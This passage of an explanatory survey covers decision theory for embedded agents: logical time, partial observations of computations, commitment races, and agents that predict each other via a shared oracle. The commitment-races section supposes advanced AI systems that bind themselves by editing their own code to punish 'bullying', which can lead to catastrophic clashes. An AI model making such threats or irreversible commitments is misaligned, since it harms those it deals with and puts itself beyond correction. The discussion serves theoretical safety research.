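All these replies have to deal with an unusual feature of the problem, which is that the payoff depends on how the agent computes as well as on what it decides. The same is true for a slow agent in a world that keeps moving. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor runs a copy of the agent, two programs that always give the same answer receive the same payoff. Here, one program may reach "one-box" by a short argument and another by a billion steps that the predictor cannot follow, and the second may find an empty box even though it also one-boxes.

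### Logical time

In Agent Simulates Predictor, each side's decision depends on what it can work out about the other's. *In Logical Time, All Games are Iterated Games* (Demski, 2018) describes such dependence as a kind of time. One computation is logically later than another if its result depends on the other's. For example, a chess player might consider moving a bishop, play out an imagined game that ends in a loss, and decide against the move. The player is then logically later than the imagined game.

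Demski calls logical time an informal aid to intuition and isn't interested in defining it formally, apart from formal work on how logical facts depend on each other. When a reader found the name odd, Demski defended it by saying that although logical truth is timeless, any system of logic has to prove things in some order.

An agent that predicts something tries to be logically later than it, so two agents that predict each other compete to be later. This can be unwise, as in the game of Chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who works out that the other will go straight has to swerve, so each driver would prefer to be logically earlier. Demski adds that the Nash equilibrium, the usual solution concept of game theory, in effect puts each player after the other, which requires a loop in logical time.

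In a simple model of logical time, a program proves theorems in order of proof length, and a theorem's logical time is the moment the program proves it. But stronger axioms can make a proof shorter, so the model has two dimensions, proof length and axiom strength. In the second case of Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent is later in proof length and the predictor is later in axiom strength.

Logical induction, described in the previous section, connects the two dimensions, because a logical inductor that computes for long enough learns to predict what stronger axioms would prove. An inductor that has run only briefly can also predict an agent that computes for far longer, if the agent's decisions settle into a pattern. These predictions can be wrong, because only running the agent's computation gives its result with certainty. Demski concludes that the late agent always adds some information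 of its own, which breaks the loop.

A further consequence, which gives the essay its title, is that an agent can study a game by looking at simpler versions of it, including the same game between players who have had less time to think. This puts the agent in the position of someone who has watched earlier rounds. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, where each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither betrays than if both do, an agent could cooperate if less thoughtful versions of the player cooperated. But in repeated games almost any outcome can be stable, including very bad ones, so more thinking does not guarantee a good result.

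### Logical time and clock time

The two kinds of time often match, as in the chess example, where the player imagines the game first and moves afterwards. They differ when something predicts a computation or runs it more than once.

| Situation | Order by the clock | Order in logical time |
|---|---|---|
| A predictor runs a copy of the agent and fills box B | The predictor fills the box before the agent decides | The decision comes before the filling |
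| Two computers calculate the same digit of π an hour apart | One result comes an hour before the other | There is only one result |
| A machine finishes a calculation that nothing uses for a decision | The calculation comes before the decision | Neither comes before the other |

Parfit's Hitchhiker, a standard problem in decision theory, shows the first kind of disagreement without involving a copy of the agent. A traveller is stranded in the desert, and a driver who is good at reading faces offers a lift only to people who will pay on reaching the city. Demski places the general connection between faces and behaviour much earlier in logical time than either person's decision. A commenter on his essay adds that the traveller needs to convince the driver that the decision to pay is already in the logical past, even though the traveller has not yet made it in clock time. During the ride, the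 traveller could still think of a reason not to pay.

The commenter also asks when agents would have reason to use compatible notions of logical time. Lamport's processes can agree on an order because they exchange messages, but two agents who imagine earlier rounds of a game may imagine different rounds.

Logical time, like causal order, has no durations. But an embedded agent can use a result only if some physical process has computed it and the agent receives it in time. In the first example of this section, the copy reaches its decision after 20 milliseconds. If the predictor then needs 2 seconds to fill the box and the agent opens it after 1 second, the logical order makes no difference to what the agent finds.

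### Partial observations of a computation

Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on *Against Time in Agent Models*, proposes a way to make logical time precise. He starts from a topological space, which is a set of points together with certain collections of points called open sets. The specialisation order ranks the points as follows:

$$x \leq y \iff \text{every open set that contains } x \text{ also contains } y.$$

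Nesov reads each point as a partial observation of a computation, and each open set as a proposition that is true at the points it contains. If $x \leq y$, then $y$ is in the logical future of $x$. By definition, a proposition that is true at one point stays true at all later points.

Suppose a program prints bits one at a time. The observation "01" is later than the observation "0", because it includes everything in "0". The observations "00" and "01" are unordered, since neither can become the other. "The output begins with 01" is an allowed proposition, because once it is true, further bits cannot make it false. "The program has printed no 1 so far" is not allowed, because it is true after "000" and false after "0001".

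Nesov wants an agent to reason at the logical moment of decision without using facts from that moment's future. This might prevent spurious proofs. An agent that can prove it will not take some action can also prove that the action would lead to any result, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. If the decision is still in the future, the agent cannot use the fact that it will not take the action.

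His proposal also distinguishes two ways an agent can know little about a computation. The agent may have observed only a few bits of the output, which puts it at an early logical time. Or it may have observed many bits, which puts it at a later logical time, but drawn only a weak conclusion from them, such as "the first bit is 0".

Demski replied by asking which propositions stay true and how an agent could restrict itself to them before it knew which ones would later fail. He also asked why one would want this restriction, and how the proposal compares with other reconstructions of time, such as Garrabrant's finite factored sets. Nesov answered that the definition of the order already guarantees that propositions stay true, and that an agent that uses only such propositions can keep all its knowledge as it makes decisions. He said he could offer only "a sense of direction and a lot of theory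 to study" on the comparison.

The proposal therefore defines the order but gives no decision procedure that uses it. It also does not cover speed, since the observation "01" is the same point whether the program took two steps or two billion to print it. A later comment in the same discussion links the order to physical time. If the open sets are regions of spacetime that no signal can leave, the specialisation order puts one event before another exactly when a signal could travel from the first to the second.

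### Commitment races

In both Agent Simulates Predictor and Chicken, an agent is penalised for knowing too much about the other side. Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The Commitment Races problem* that this can lead agents to commit too early. His argument is about consequentialists, meaning agents that choose only by expected consequences and ignore history, such as whether someone created the situation by making threats. Such agents give in to credible threats and make threats when they expect others to give in.

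In Chicken, suppose a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, the driver who swerves loses 1, and each loses 10 in a crash. Driver A commits to going straight after three steps of thinking. Driver B plans to think for ten steps, but at step 6 works out from A's program that A has committed. B will now lose 1 if it swerves and 10 if it goes straight, so it swerves. If B had committed to going straight at step 2, and A had worked this out before making its own commitment, A would have swerved.

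Kokotajlo notes that "first" and "later" refer here to each agent's own timeline of thoughts, not to clock time. The outcome depends on which commitments each agent has learned about when it chooses. Making B's processor a hundred times faster would not help B, because it would still discover A's commitment at step 6 of its reasoning and would still swerve. B might do better if it thought less about A.

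Both agents may commit before either learns of the other's commitment, in which case the two drivers crash. In Kokotajlo's larger example, two advanced AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define a fair demand differently. One uses the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get.

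The two definitions can conflict. Suppose A and B divide 10 units, and B can use at most 5. The Nash solution gives each of them 5. The most A could get is 10 and the most B could get is 5, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A 6.67 and B 3.33. If A insists on 6.67 and B insists on 5, no division satisfies both, because their demands add up to 11.67.

Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races are a big problem, and he considers three objections. The first is that capable agents would foresee such disasters and make better commitments. He answers that agents are under pressure to commit early, when they know least, so they may not yet be capable enough to see the problem. The second is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He replies that software can bind itself by changing its own code, which makes its commitments more extreme and more credible, and that some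 AI systems may be harder to retaliate against. The third is that an agent who falls for "commit now, before the others do" would fall for many other foolish arguments and so be harmless. He hopes this is true but would not rely on it.

An agent can reduce the reward for committing first by sometimes refusing unfair demands. Suppose two agents divide $10 and both get nothing if they disagree. If one commits to demanding $6, the other can accept with a probability of just under 5/6. The first agent then gets slightly less on average than the $5 it would get by asking for half. Committing earlier does not change this calculation.

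The policy works if the other agent anticipates it and responds to incentives. If the other agent has already committed and will not reconsider, refusing lowers the refusing agent's average payoff from $4 to about $3.33. The policy also depends on an agreed idea of fairness, which the agents in Kokotajlo's example lack.

Another possible remedy is a compulsory delay, in which no commitment binds an agent until a fixed period has passed. Each agent can then confirm or withdraw its commitment in light of the others'. The rule needs a clock that all the agents accept. It would be hard to apply between agents who reason about each other without communicating, because they share no moment at which the delay begins.

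### Embedded agents that predict each other

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) presents a theory in which agents predict each other without any of them having to go first. Like Joint AIXI, each agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations. Its hypotheses therefore describe whole universes, including the agent, its environment and any other agents.

An agent's choice can be evidence about what similar agents will choose. Suppose each player in the Prisoner's Dilemma gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a player who defects alone gets 5 and the other gets 0. If the agent expects the other player to make the same choice with probability $q$, cooperating has an expected payoff of $3q$ and defecting has an expected payoff of $q + 5(1-q)$. Cooperating is better if $q$ is above 5/7. An exact copy is certain to make the same choice, so the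 agent cooperates with it.

Learning to predict other agents requires what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that the agent gives nonzero probability to the universe it is in. AIXI lacks one when its environment contains a second AIXI. Adding the missing policy to an agent's hypotheses does not solve the problem, because if agent 1 adds agent 2's policy, agent 1's own best policy may change. Agent 2 then has to add that new policy, which may change agent 2's policy, and so on.

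The framework ends this regress with an alternative to the reflective oracle described earlier. A program can query this oracle for whether the probability that the next bit after a given sequence is 1 exceeds some number. The answer comes from a weighted average over all programs that can consult the same oracle. The oracle's answers therefore depend on each other, but the paper proves that a consistent set of answers exists.

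Random answers prevent contradictions, as they do for the reflective oracle. Suppose a program asks a reflective oracle whether the program will print 1 with a probability above one half, and then prints 1 only if the answer is "no". If the oracle always gave the same answer, it would be wrong. If it answers "yes" half the time, the program prints 1 with a probability of exactly one half, and the oracle may give either answer in that case.

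If the agents' beliefs contain a grain of truth and some further conditions hold, their predictions become accurate and their behaviour approaches an equilibrium. In this equilibrium, each agent's policy is best according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with those of others.

These results leave out most constraints of time. The agents and the environment still take turns, and in each turn all the agents act at the same time, without seeing each other's current actions. Before printing each bit, a program has to fix the number of questions it will ask the oracle, but the computation around those questions may be infinite. The agents are not computable. Because the number of questions is limited, an agent that uses this oracle can plan only a finite number of turns ahead, while the older oracle allows planning without such a limit.

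No agent can be faster or logically later than another in this framework, because they all consult the same oracle. The paper calls this a form of "precomputed consistency" and leaves removing the shared oracle to future work. Two agents built separately would not share an oracle and would have to work out their predictions of each other while both were running.

The paper suggests that a neural network trained on data from interacting agents could be a practical substitute. The network would make predictions without simulating agents that simulate each other, so it could not get stuck in a regress. If its predictions are imperfect, the agent can reason explicitly about what the other agent predicts, to a depth of $k$ levels. An ideal agent would gain nothing from this, since it involves no new observations. For an embedded agent, each level takes time, and the other agent may act before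 the reasoning is finished.
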